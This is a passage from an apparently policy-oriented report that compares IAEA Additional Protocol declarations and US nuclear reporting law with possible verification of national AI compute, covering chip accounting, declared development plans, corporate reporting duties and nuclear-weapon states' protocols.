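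If the missing chips were H100s, they could complete the 90-day training run from the earlier example in about 113 days. But they may not be missing at all, because the figures could be wrong. If the company lists could be off by up to 10 percent (1,400 chips) and the estimate of small holdings by up to 20 percent (5,000 chips), the number unaccounted for could range from 1,600, if both figures are too low by the full amount, to 14,400, if both are too high by the full amount. Any error in the opening stock would also change the result.

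Ruritania could also make the gap disappear by calculating its small holdings as whatever remains after the other entries. The figure would then be 33,000 instead of 25,000, and the balance would be zero every year, however many chips someone had hidden. The estimate of small holdings must therefore come from separate evidence, such as sales records or a survey of owners.

Or Ruritania might write off another 8,000 chips as scrap, without inspectors present. Inspectors could roughly check the total against evidence on service life. At the H100's annual replacement rate of 0.82 percent, a stock of 400,000 would lose about 3,300 chips a year, so a claim of 10,000 would be about three times the expected number. Owners also scrap working chips when better ones arrive, but they would have little reason to do so while used chips sold for more than they had cost new.

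Small gaps can add up. Nuclear accounts start each period with the stock that the operator physically found, so a loss appears in one period's balance but not in later ones. If Ruritania accounted for its chips this way and lost 8,000 every year, 40,000 would be gone after five years, although each year's gap might pass as a counting error. The verification body should therefore keep a running total of the gaps.

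Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty by sampling. Suppose they picked 400 chips at random from the register of small holdings and asked to see them. If the owners could not produce 32 of the 400, or 8 percent, about 2,000 of the 25,000 registered chips would probably be missing, with a likely range of 1,300 to 2,700.

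## Declaring ten-year plans

Under Article 2.a.(x) of the Additional Protocol, a state declares its "general plans for the succeeding ten-year period" for developing the nuclear fuel cycle, including research, once "the appropriate authorities" have approved them. Nearly all the other items it declares concern places, goods and work that already exist. A yearly count of AI accelerators likewise shows only what a country already has.

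### General and approved

A short statement is enough for a "general" plan. The IAEA asks for the intended result, the location and a target date or overall schedule, so that its analysts can see where the state's programme is heading. The form has no field for costs, suppliers or designs. If a planned research project has no link to the state's own nuclear programme, the state should explain why. It may, for example, be part of a joint project with another country.

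The appropriate authorities must also have "approved" a plan before it has to be declared. These authorities are the government bodies responsible for long-range planning of the fuel cycle, so a study of options, a minister's speech or a vote by an electricity company's board does not count as approval. A government could put off declaring a plan by leaving it in draft. The form does not require the date of approval, so inspectors who found undeclared foundations would first have to ask when officials approved the plan.

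The coverage of private plans narrowed during drafting. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the second draft covered any plan the government learned of, but the third covered only work that the state owned, funded or authorised. The negotiators never restored other private plans. The IAEA still asks for private plans that the authorities have approved. A reactor that a company has decided to build therefore enters the declaration only once a planning ministry approves it.

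A project leaves the plan when another reporting duty takes over. For a new nuclear plant, that duty is to supply design information, which the rules adopted in 1992 require as soon as the state decides to build. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would similarly require preliminary design information when the decision is made to change a plant's purpose. A planned research project moves to the research declaration when it begins. The state records each move in its next update, so inspectors can follow a project from one declaration to another.

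### A smaller power station and a conditional experiment

In October 2001 Ruritania plans a power station in the west of the country with three reactors of about 1,200 MW each. In its first update, it cuts the project to two reactors of 1,300 MW each and names the site, Calorica. The planned capacity falls by about 28 percent, from about 3,600 MW to 2,600 MW. Construction is due to start by February 2005 on the first reactor and a year later on the second.

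Ruritania breaks no rule by changing its plans, but other parts of its programme should change too. If a foreign supplier reported shipping a third reactor vessel, inspectors could ask where it was going. They would have a more serious question if Ruritania still planned to enlarge its enrichment plant to fuel three reactors, because the spare capacity could also produce material for a bomb.

Ruritania's plan also includes the laser enrichment tests in building RA-18, which will go ahead only if a feasibility study succeeds. A state therefore has to declare an approved plan even if it may never carry it out. The tests could start in 2003, although the study runs until the end of that year, so an analyst might ask whether the study's outcome has already been decided. Ruritania does not mention the tests in its first update, so the plan remains in effect. If the study fails, Ruritania should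 withdraw the entry, and any later purchase of enrichment lasers would need another explanation.

A government with a secret programme could leave it out of the plan or invent a civilian project to explain its purchases. The invented project would have to match years of later entries on sites, imports and research. Powell argued in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that the broad information in the Protocol's declarations as a whole makes the early stages of a weapons programme much harder to hide.

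### A national AI compute plan

An AI plan would need to cover power, sites, accelerator purchases, chip production and large research programmes. The invented example below is Ruritania's plan as of 31 December 2026. It covers Birch's Lowmarsh campus and a new campus, Saltby, which the government has approved.

| Part | Entry for 2027 to 2029 | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
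| Power | 120 MW of gas turbines at Lowmarsh in 2027; a 480 MW grid connection at Saltby in 2029 | Permits, grid records and satellite images |
| Sites | Hall H-3 at Lowmarsh, 100 MW for computing; Saltby, 400 MW for computing | Site declarations |
| Accelerator purchases | 41,000 B300s for H-3 in 2027; model for Saltby undecided | Exporters' reports |
| Chip production | Output to rise from 20,000 accelerators a year to 60,000 in 2029 | Factory declarations and deliveries of memory |
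| Research | State programme to train single models across both campuses, from 2028 | Research declarations and cables between the campuses |

Suppose exporters report sending 70,000 B300s to Lowmarsh in 2027. H-3 can power about 41,000, and the empty half of the neighbouring hall can power about 20,500 more, which leaves about 8,500 that neither hall could power. These could be spares or an early delivery for Saltby. Without the plan, inspectors would not know about Saltby and could not compare the shipment with Birch's planned purchases.

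### China's target for 2030

China already has something close to a state plan. In September 2026 its industry ministry set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing", meaning computing capacity for AI, by 2030 (TechNode, *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030*, 2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The ministry put existing capacity at the end of June at 2,185 EFLOPS (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026), which is 22 percent of the target.

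Six months earlier the figure was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to the National Data Administration's yearly report, summarised in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Capacity grew by 595 EFLOPS, or about 37 percent, in half a year, though the two agencies may count differently. It would need to grow by only 40 percent a year to reach the target by the end of 2030. China would reach the target in late 2028 if capacity kept growing by 37 percent every six months, but not until late 2032 if it kept adding 595 EFLOPS every six months. Regular updates would soon show which path China was on.

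A ministry's target clearly counts as approved, but a national total doesn't identify any sites for inspectors to visit. The unit also needs a definition, because 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 2.2 million H100s at their 16-bit speed but 1.1 million at their 8-bit speed. The government could probably supply more detail, since the ministry says it now monitors computing power nationwide (China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026)).

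### OpenAI's campuses

The largest American plans are private, and they change often. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion program of AI data centers, at the White House in January 2025. Eighteen months later the project faced serious risks, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026). In August 2026 Nvidia restructured its guarantee for OpenAI's planned 8 GW campus in Ohio so that it backs a first phase of 4.25 GW (Lilly, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, 2026). A declaration would have to separate that phase from the rest of the project.

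On the same day, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gave a capacity of 10 GW for what appears to be the same campus. The figures may differ because 8 GW covers the computing equipment and 10 GW covers the whole campus, including cooling. A plan that did not specify which figure it used could be off by a quarter from the start.

Epoch AI tracks 96 of the world's largest AI sites, and on 18 November 2026 it counted 76 as operating and 20 as under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. An operating site may still be far from its planned size. OpenAI's New Mexico campus is under construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, more than twice China's entire official capacity in June 2026 on either conversion.

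Delays can also create projects that no long-term plan would contain. By September, with gigawatt projects running late, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW (Uko 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). A plan that listed only the largest campuses would miss sites this small, although 30 MW can power about 10,000 B300s.

The Protocol's wording fits these projects badly because companies and their lenders decide what to build, and the local authorities that issue building permits have no long-range responsibility for AI computing. The US government could therefore argue that nobody had "approved" the Ohio campus in the Protocol's sense. An AI agreement should probably be triggered by a commercial event instead, such as a company signing contracts for more than 10 MW of power in total.

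### Europe's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training AI models (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It had raised the number after strong interest in 2025. The EU hopes for more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). But only about €1 billion, or 3 percent of the total, was firmly committed when the call opened (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026).

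None of the seven exists yet. Europe does have a group of public supercomputers, including JUPITER, one of the ten most powerful in the world. Another large machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that procures them. A declaration would list Alice Recoque with a location and a date, but the gigafactories would be a single entry without an address until the EU chose the winners. The agreement would also have to settle whether the EU or the host country declares each site, or the same site could appear twice.

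### Ten years or three

Ten years suits nuclear power because reactors take so long to build. Ruritania's power station is in the plan more than three years before construction is due to start. AI hardware changes too quickly for a ten-year forecast to mean much. Suppose a planner assumed that the capacity of the largest AI data center would double every nine months, instead of every seven as Epoch AI has found:

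| Horizon | Growth if capacity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 9 months | Actual capacity ÷ planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 6.3-fold | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 16-fold | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 145,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 14 |

Growth cannot continue at either rate for ten years, and nobody knows when it will slow. A ten-year figure for accelerators would therefore be so uncertain that inspectors could not treat a large departure from it as suspicious.

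If the planning horizon is shorter than the time from approval to operation, inspectors will learn of a hall only when it is nearly finished. With the Protocol's long reporting delays, a two-year plan might reach the verification body with less than eight months left, so a two-year horizon would work only with much faster reporting.

A rolling three-year plan, updated every quarter, seems the best compromise for halls and accelerators. Each January the state would add a new third year and revise the other two. Three years is long enough to cover the New Mexico campus from September 2026 to its projected size in late 2028. A three-year plan would also keep most of the benefit of the nuclear plan, because inspectors mainly compare plans with current imports, construction and research, which all relate to the next few years. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take longer to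 build, so a state could still declare them ten years ahead.

The main drawback of three-year plans would be that they omit long-range targets. A Chinese plan made at the end of 2026 would end in 2029, a year before the ministry's target date. The agreement could require states to attach any longer-range target they had formally adopted.

The verification body should also keep every old version of each plan. If Ruritania cut Saltby's planned capacity from 400 MW to 200 MW but kept importing enough accelerators for the original design, inspectors could learn what the imports had been for only from the earlier plan. If Saltby's new plan did not account for them, inspectors would have a reason to look for another site.

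### Whether plans encourage a race

Some governments disliked declaring nuclear plans too. Thailand said in March 1996 that descriptions of planned research should not violate states' sovereign rights, though it did not explain how they could. Germany and Brazil later proposed deleting the whole item, while the Netherlands, Australia, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic defended it.

A rival that read about Saltby in Ruritania's AI declaration would learn how much capacity it needed to match, and by when. It might respond to the full 400 MW planned even if Ruritania later built only half of that. Disclosing Birch's planned purchases would also help competing buyers and show suppliers how badly Birch needed their chips.

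But secrecy can also encourage a rival to build more. In the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the United States expanded its missile programme. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than feared. A government that could see only Lowmarsh's cooling equipment would be similarly unsure how much computing power the halls held and, if cautious, would prepare for the highest estimate.

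This reply holds only when a country's actual plans are less alarming than what its rival would otherwise guess. If Ruritania intended to overtake its rival, an honest plan would give the rival three years to respond. Declared plans are therefore safer in an agreement that also limits computing power, because each side can then see that the other intends to stay within the limit. Without a limit, the case for declaring plans depends on whether governments tend to overestimate each other.

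Much of the information is already public, as the Chinese, American and European plans show. Major nuclear-power countries also publish medium- or long-term plans, according to a draft of the Hiroshima Report (2014), a survey of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation. The new information in an AI declaration would mostly concern purchases, smaller sites and unannounced government projects. The verification body could keep those entries confidential and give other governments only annual national totals. Rivals would learn less about Birch's strategy, but they would have to take the body's word that the totals matched the entries.

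## How the United States made companies report

A state can declare Birch's purchases only if Birch reports them to the government. In the United States, the treaty with the IAEA did not by itself require companies to report, so Congress had to pass a law and four federal agencies had to write rules. The government signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, and the first company reports were due in December 2008.

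### Ten and a half years from signature to force

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature in Vienna | 12 June 1998 | – |
| President Bush sends the protocol to the Senate | 9 May 2002 | 47 |
| The Senate consents, with conditions | 31 March 2004 | 23 |
| The Additional Protocol Implementation Act becomes law | 18 December 2006 | 33 |
| The Commerce Department issues its final rule | 31 October 2008 | 22 |
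| Entry into force, according to the IAEA | 6 January 2009 | 2 |

Part of the delay arose because some steps had to wait for others. The Commerce Department's final rule, *Additional Protocol Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008), lists five requirements: Senate consent, an implementing statute, an executive order, rules from the four agencies, and a presidential certification that the government would meet the Senate's conditions. The agencies could not require reports until Congress gave them the power, and the president did not divide the work among them until February 2008, more than a year after the Act.

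Protecting secrets also took time. The United States may withhold activities of direct national security significance, so officials had to work out where those took place and how to protect them. Two of the Senate's conditions required the government, within 180 days of ratification, to have assessed the vulnerability of sensitive sites, trained their staff in security and counter-intelligence, and prepared them for managed access. Seven departments and agencies, including the CIA, had to agree on such matters, which probably explains some of the four years that passed before the Senate received the text.

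The United States also faced no deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to accept safeguards, and other countries went ahead without it, with 61 having signed protocols by March 2002. The IAEA lost little by waiting, because it was looking for secret bomb programmes in states that had promised not to have any. An AI agreement could not go so long without the United States, whose companies own many of the largest campuses.

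Once the law was in place, the remaining steps went quickly. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in July 2008, received comments from one commenter, and issued the final rule three months later. Companies then had one month to file.

### Who reports to whom

Three agencies share the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants and materials, covers its own licensees and those of the US states that license on its behalf. The Energy Department reports on its own laboratories and plants. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also controls chip exports, covers nearly everyone else, including universities, machine shops and uranium mines.

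All companies, including those licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), send their forms to the Commerce Department, which runs the national database, according to the NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. A company still has to know which agency regulates it, but the government does not have to merge three incompatible sets of records.

There are 17 forms for ordinary locations and another 17 for sites that the IAEA has selected for inspection. State-funded research goes on form AP-3 and private research on AP-4. A private laboratory must file AP-4 even though the United States is only obliged to make its best effort to report such research to the IAEA. A manufacturer uses form AP-5 to give its name and address, a brief description of its operations and its estimated yearly production.

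The deadlines leave the government time to check what it receives:

| Report | Company's deadline | Government's deadline in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| New activity, yearly update or "no changes" | 31 January | 15 May |
| Exports | 15 days after the quarter ends | 60 days after the quarter ends |
| Import confirmation | 30 days after the bureau's notice | 60 days after the IAEA's request |
| Clarification for the IAEA | 15 days after the bureau's notice | None fixed |
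| Correction of an error | 30 days after discovery | None fixed |

A company that is unsure whether it must report can describe its work to the bureau and get a written answer within ten business days. If it files a report that the rules do not require, the bureau tells it so and keeps no record of the report. Both practices would suit AI, where many companies would be unsure about the research categories and nervous about volunteering too much.

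Companies must keep their supporting records for three years. Anyone who buys a reporting location partway through a year and files for the whole year must obtain the seller's records. The bureau also periodically asks companies for information to check their compliance, and they have 30 days to reply.

A company that deliberately fails to report or keep records faces a fine of up to $25,000 for each violation. One that deliberately keeps inspectors out faces the same fine for each day it does so. Both are also crimes, with up to five years in prison. American law therefore punishes failure to report more harshly than British law, under which someone who never sends a notice faces only a fine. But the American offences all require wilfulness, so a machine shop that has never heard of the rules commits none of them. The fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, since $25,000 was less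 than the price of one H100 in 2025.

### From company forms to a national declaration

Once a year, the Commerce Department combines the companies' reports with those from other agencies, and officials across the government review every entry. They remove anything covered by the national security exclusion. Congress then reviews the draft before the government sends it to the IAEA.

This review is thorough but slow, and it makes corrections hard to deliver. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed moving the forms online in *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2021), where it said that it generally could not process amended reports in time for the yearly declaration and that sending them separately afterwards was impractical. The IAEA might therefore keep using a wrong production figure even after the company had corrected it within 30 days, as the law requires.

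The 2021 proposal would have required companies under the Commerce Department's rules to file through a website. In July 2026, the bureau still asked for completed forms by post, according to its page *U.S. Additional Protocol*. Filing by post is hardly a problem for a mine that reports once a year, but it would be for AI accelerators, because the useful checks depend on matching thousands of serial numbers within weeks.

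### How many companies report

The official figures are easy to misread, because each notice counts something different:

| Notice | Reporters | Hours a year | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, April 2026 | 11 | 4,026 | All IAEA-related duties of certain NRC licensees, including accounts of nuclear material |
| Commerce, December 2023 | 549 "respondents" | 920 | Additional Protocol forms |
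| Commerce, December 2021 | About 100 | 920 | Additional Protocol forms; 308 of them for 2019 |
| Commerce, October 2008 | 129 (forecast) | 3,357 | Forms, visits and compliance checks |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Collection* (2026) gives the newest and highest figure, 366 hours for each reporter. That figure includes inventories and inspections under the older safeguards agreements, and about six organisations in US Caribbean territories, so it does not measure the time an expanded declaration alone takes.

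The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) lists 549 respondents, but these are probably forms or responses rather than companies. Each response takes between 23 minutes and six hours, and the total of 920 hours is the same as in 2021, when the bureau estimated that about 100 organisations were filing. The 2021 figures are the most informative, and work out at about nine hours and $427 a year for each organisation.

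The paperwork also took less time than expected. In 2008 the bureau forecast 2,161 hours a year for the forms alone, more than twice the later estimate. A visit was a much bigger burden. For planning, the bureau assumed two visits a year, each taking 576 hours of work, or about 14 weeks for one person.

### Inspectors on private premises

The IAEA cannot simply arrive at an American factory. Under *22 USC 8121*, part of the implementing act, no visit may take place without the government's authorisation. A visit to a company under the Commerce Department's rules then goes as follows:

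1. The IAEA notifies the government at least 24 hours before its inspectors arrive.
2. The bureau sends the company a written notice with the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing that location, the planned activities and the inspectors' names.
3. The company has four hours to consent. If it does not, the bureau asks a court for an administrative warrant, which permits an official inspection without suspicion of a crime.
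4. If time allows, government staff go ahead to help the company prepare, free of charge.
5. The inspectors arrive with a government "host team", which stays with them throughout. The company may brief them for up to an hour.
6. The inspectors do their work, and take away no document, photograph or sample without the host team's consent.
7. The IAEA reports to the government, which passes the results to the company as far as it can.

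If a company refuses, the government has about 20 hours left to get a warrant. For visits at two hours' notice or less, the U.S. Code lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches allow.

Inspectors may examine production and shipping records, but not prices, sales, personnel files or patent data unless the head of the host team decides that the inspectors need them. Research data has the same protection unless the company has reported the research. Environmental sampling, the IAEA's best tool for finding undeclared work, cannot begin until the president has notified Congress of a decision to permit it.

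The commenter in 2008 worried that nobody had defined confidential business information. The bureau replied that the company first judges what is confidential, and the host team would then agree on measures such as covering equipment or removing papers. The host team excludes staff from the agencies for environmental protection, mine safety and workplace safety, so a mine owner can let the IAEA in without also admitting officials who might fine the mine for unrelated violations.

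### The AI reporting rule of 2023 and 2024

The same Commerce Department bureau nearly acquired a similar role for AI. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president collect information from industries important to national defence. It required companies to report:

- training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA
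- how they protected those models, who held the parameters, and the results of safety tests
- the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to turn this into a regular duty, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have reported every quarter if they had passed the threshold for training runs or clusters, or planned to within six months. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify.

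The thresholds were high. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second needs 50,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision. Lowmarsh, with its 60,000 B300s, would have exceeded the hardware threshold. A campus with 40,000 H100s would have fallen below it, even though it could finish a reportable training run in under three months. The government would have learned of the run without receiving a separate entry for the hardware.

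President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the bureau never made the rule final. The nuclear rules have lasted through several changes of administration because they rest on a treaty and a statute, which no president can cancel immediately by signing an order.

### The position in December 2026

The federal government now relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 29 September.

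An executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. How voluntary it is remains disputed. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. According to The Information (2026), the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

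*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Measure | Information it would give the government | Use in a national declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule (abandoned) | Large training runs and clusters | Good for the largest developers |
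| White House accord | Audits of six companies' internal controls | Poor |
| Pre-release access | The model itself, shortly before release | Poor for hardware; some use for safety tests |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Limited |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Applications for approval before release | Fair for a list of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Findings of government evaluators inside companies | Fair, and useful for checking other entries |

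The accord would contribute least. An auditor can confirm that Google has a sound procedure for approving training runs without recording how many accelerators Google owns or where they are. Microsoft and Amazon, which run some of the largest data centers, are not among the six. Access to a model before release comes too late to reveal a training run in progress, and a company that never releases a model may have nothing to submit.

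The MONITOR Act would produce something closer to a declaration, because an application names a developer and a model. A regulator could add questions about where the company trained the model and how much compute it used. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could check the answers on the spot, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. But all three bills focus on models and their developers. A company that rents out 50,000 accelerators could go unnoticed unless the regulator asked about hardware.

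State law does not fill this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it does not require an inventory of chips.

### What could transfer to AI

Much of the nuclear reporting system could be reused for AI. The Commerce Department already has separate forms for buildings, research, manufacturing and imports, and the bureau knows the chip companies from its export-control work. A company could describe Lowmarsh on the building form if it had new fields for accelerators, power and users. If 200 campuses filed every quarter, they would send 800 forms a year, compared with 308 nuclear forms for 2019, so volume would not be the main difficulty.

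The yearly review would have to become quarterly. If companies reported accelerators within 15 days of each quarter's end and the government had 60 days to send the declaration, officials would have 45 days to check the reports. They would need permanent staff and a way to forward corrections immediately.

The rules on visits are probably the most useful part to copy. An AI host team could exclude competition and copyright officials, just as the nuclear host team excludes safety regulators, so that companies had less to fear from admitting inspectors. Protecting research data would need more thought. The protection works in a centrifuge workshop because inspectors can learn most of what they need from the machines and the shipping records. In a data center, the logs that show how much compute a training run used may also reveal how the company trains its models. The law would have to separate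 these two kinds of information, for example by letting inspectors see compute totals but not code.

Some of this could start without Congress. The Defense Department's procurement rules already state, in *204.470-1 General*, that the United States must declare private as well as public nuclear activities and may have to admit inspectors. Federal contracts could similarly require AI suppliers to report their hardware. But this would apply only to companies that want government business, such as Alder, and they could decline the contract.

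A complete declaration would need a statute. The 2006 Act authorises visits only under the nuclear protocol, so a foreign inspector would have no right to enter an AI campus if its owner objected. Only a law can impose a lasting duty on every company, with penalties large enough to matter to a big developer. The government also needs clear permission to send companies' information abroad. The 2006 Act exempts nuclear reports from freedom-of-information requests, and everyone who files one knows that its contents may go to the IAEA. Under the Defense Production Act, the government may not disclose information a company gave in confidence unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence, so even if the 2024 rule had taken effect, its data might have been hard to use in an international declaration.

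Congress could pass the reporting law before any agreement exists. The government would at first use the information for its own purposes, and a clause would let it share specified fields with a verification body once a treaty was in force. American companies would certainly object to reporting before their foreign competitors. The nuclear forms take about nine hours a year, but an inventory of accelerators with serial numbers would take much longer. But the government could submit its first declaration within months of ratification, and it would have found the errors in its forms before a foreign inspector did.

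## What nuclear-weapon states declare, and duties for AI leaders

American companies file nuclear reports because of an agreement that the United States made voluntarily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. It exempts the five countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, so weapons plutonium found in one of these five would not violate it.

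### Why the nuclear powers volunteered

In the 1960s, governments with growing nuclear industries worried that inspections would raise their companies' costs and expose trade secrets, while American competitors would avoid both. In 1967 President Johnson promised to allow IAEA safeguards at all American nuclear facilities except those important to national security. The promise was critical to winning over Germany and Japan.

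In a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made one. The American agreement entered into force in 1980, and China's, the last of the five, in 1989. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* that the agreements' stated purpose was to show other states that they would not suffer a "commercial disadvantage".

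Nuclear-weapon states control which facilities they offer for inspection. The United States decides which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. The United States can remove a facility from the list if the facility takes on a national security role, and can move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one. The Soviet agreement likewise covers only peaceful facilities that the government designates.

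These offers did little to equalise costs. In 2009, according to Uribe and colleagues, the American facilities under safeguards were a plant for highly enriched uranium and a store of weapons plutonium, neither of which competed with a German or Japanese power company. Russia had no facilities under safeguards.

The complaint about unequal burdens therefore returned when the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol in 1996. At first the nuclear powers joined India in arguing that the protocol's title should refer only to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. By January 1997 most of them had decided to accept some of the protocol's measures. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Australia wanted them to consult the IAEA before choosing which measures to accept, but China and Russia had this requirement removed. Each of the five announced the measures it had chosen on 15 May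 1997, at the meeting that approved the model text.

### Five protocols compared

Britain accepted only measures that would help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in states without nuclear weapons or improve safeguards at British facilities open to inspection, according to ONR's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025). France, Russia and China made similar choices, while the United States accepted the whole Model Additional Protocol but added an exclusion.

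In the table, "linked" means that the state reports an activity only if the activity involves a state without nuclear weapons. The British entries follow the treaty text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024). The French, Russian and Chinese entries mostly follow Uribe and colleagues.

| Article of the model | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
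|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2009 | 2004; new text 2020 | 2004 | 2007 | 2002 |
| 2.a.(i) State-backed research | Full | Linked | Linked | Linked | Omitted |
| 2.a.(ii) Operating information | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Omitted |
| 2.a.(iii) Buildings on sites | Full | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| 2.a.(iv) Manufacturing | Full | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
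| 2.a.(v) Mines | Full | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| 2.a.(vi) Raw uranium and thorium | Full | Linked trade, no domestic stocks | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| 2.a.(vii) Exempted material | Full | Linked | Omitted | Omitted | Linked |
| 2.a.(viii) Waste | Full | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| 2.a.(ix) Equipment exports | Full | Linked | Linked | Linked | Probably linked |
| 2.a.(ix) Import confirmation | Full | Linked | Linked | Linked | Omitted |
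| 2.a.(x) Ten-year plans | Full | All civil plans | Linked | Omitted | Linked |
| 2.b Private research; places near sites | Full | Linked research only | Linked research only | Linked research only | Linked, on request |
| 4–8 Complementary access | Yes | Yes, for narrower purposes | Yes, for narrower purposes | None | None |
| 9 Sampling over wide areas | Yes | Only to detect activity in other states | None | None | None |
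| Security exclusion | National security | None | None | Security or "national interest" | None |

The Chinese entry for exports is uncertain. Uribe and colleagues write that China omits Article 2.a.(ix), but they describe only the import clause, and their table does not list the omission. They also give two dates for when Russia's protocol entered into force. The later date, 16 October 2007, fits RIA Novosti's *Putin signs law on ratification of additional protocol with IAEA* (2007), which was published two weeks earlier.

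The largest gap is in the row for buildings. The first British protocol and the French one took effect on 30 April 2004, the same day as Euratom's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which covers 13 European Union members without nuclear weapons. Since that day Germany has had to describe every building on its nuclear sites, while France has had to describe none. (Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shares the reporting with its members.)

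Even when states report only activities linked to other states, the reports can cover a good deal. ONR counts every country except the five nuclear-weapon states as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so British companies must report equipment they export to India, Pakistan or Israel, although all three have nuclear weapons. British and French research reports also include work that uses nuclear material, which the model does not require. In France, *Loi 2016-113* (2016) requires a yearly report from any person or body, public or private, that does fuel-cycle research with a partner in a state without nuclear weapons. France passed this law about twelve years after its protocol took effect.

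British access rules are weaker than those of the Model Additional Protocol in a less obvious way. Inspectors cannot choose a place just to check that it has no undeclared nuclear activity, since Britain may lawfully have some. They need a question about the declaration, or a reason connected with safeguards at a designated facility. When Britain arranges managed access, it must let them settle their question, but it need not meet the model's requirement for "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is present.

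India never joined the treaty, and in 1997 it told the IAEA Board that the protocol was not relevant to it. It later negotiated its own, which entered into force in July 2014. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website on disarmament, India's protocol resembles China's and Russia's in that India provides information but accepts no complementary access. In 2019 the IAEA applied safeguards to ten Indian power reactors and four other facilities, and concluded that the items under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use. That conclusion did not cover the rest of India's nuclear programme.

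### The American national security exclusion

Article 1.b of the American protocol lets the United States decline to apply the protocol wherever doing so would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and data connected with such activities. The government can leave such a place out of its declaration, refuse a visit, or allow the visit but forbid a particular inspection method. It has said, for example, that it will not permit environmental sampling at current or former weapons production sites.

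The United States alone decides when to use the exclusion and does not have to explain its decision to the IAEA. Within the government, the department or agency responsible for the activity decides, following agreed principles and subject to the president's authority. Uribe and colleagues report that the exclusion covers everything under the Defense Department's jurisdiction, including some facilities that contractors own and run.

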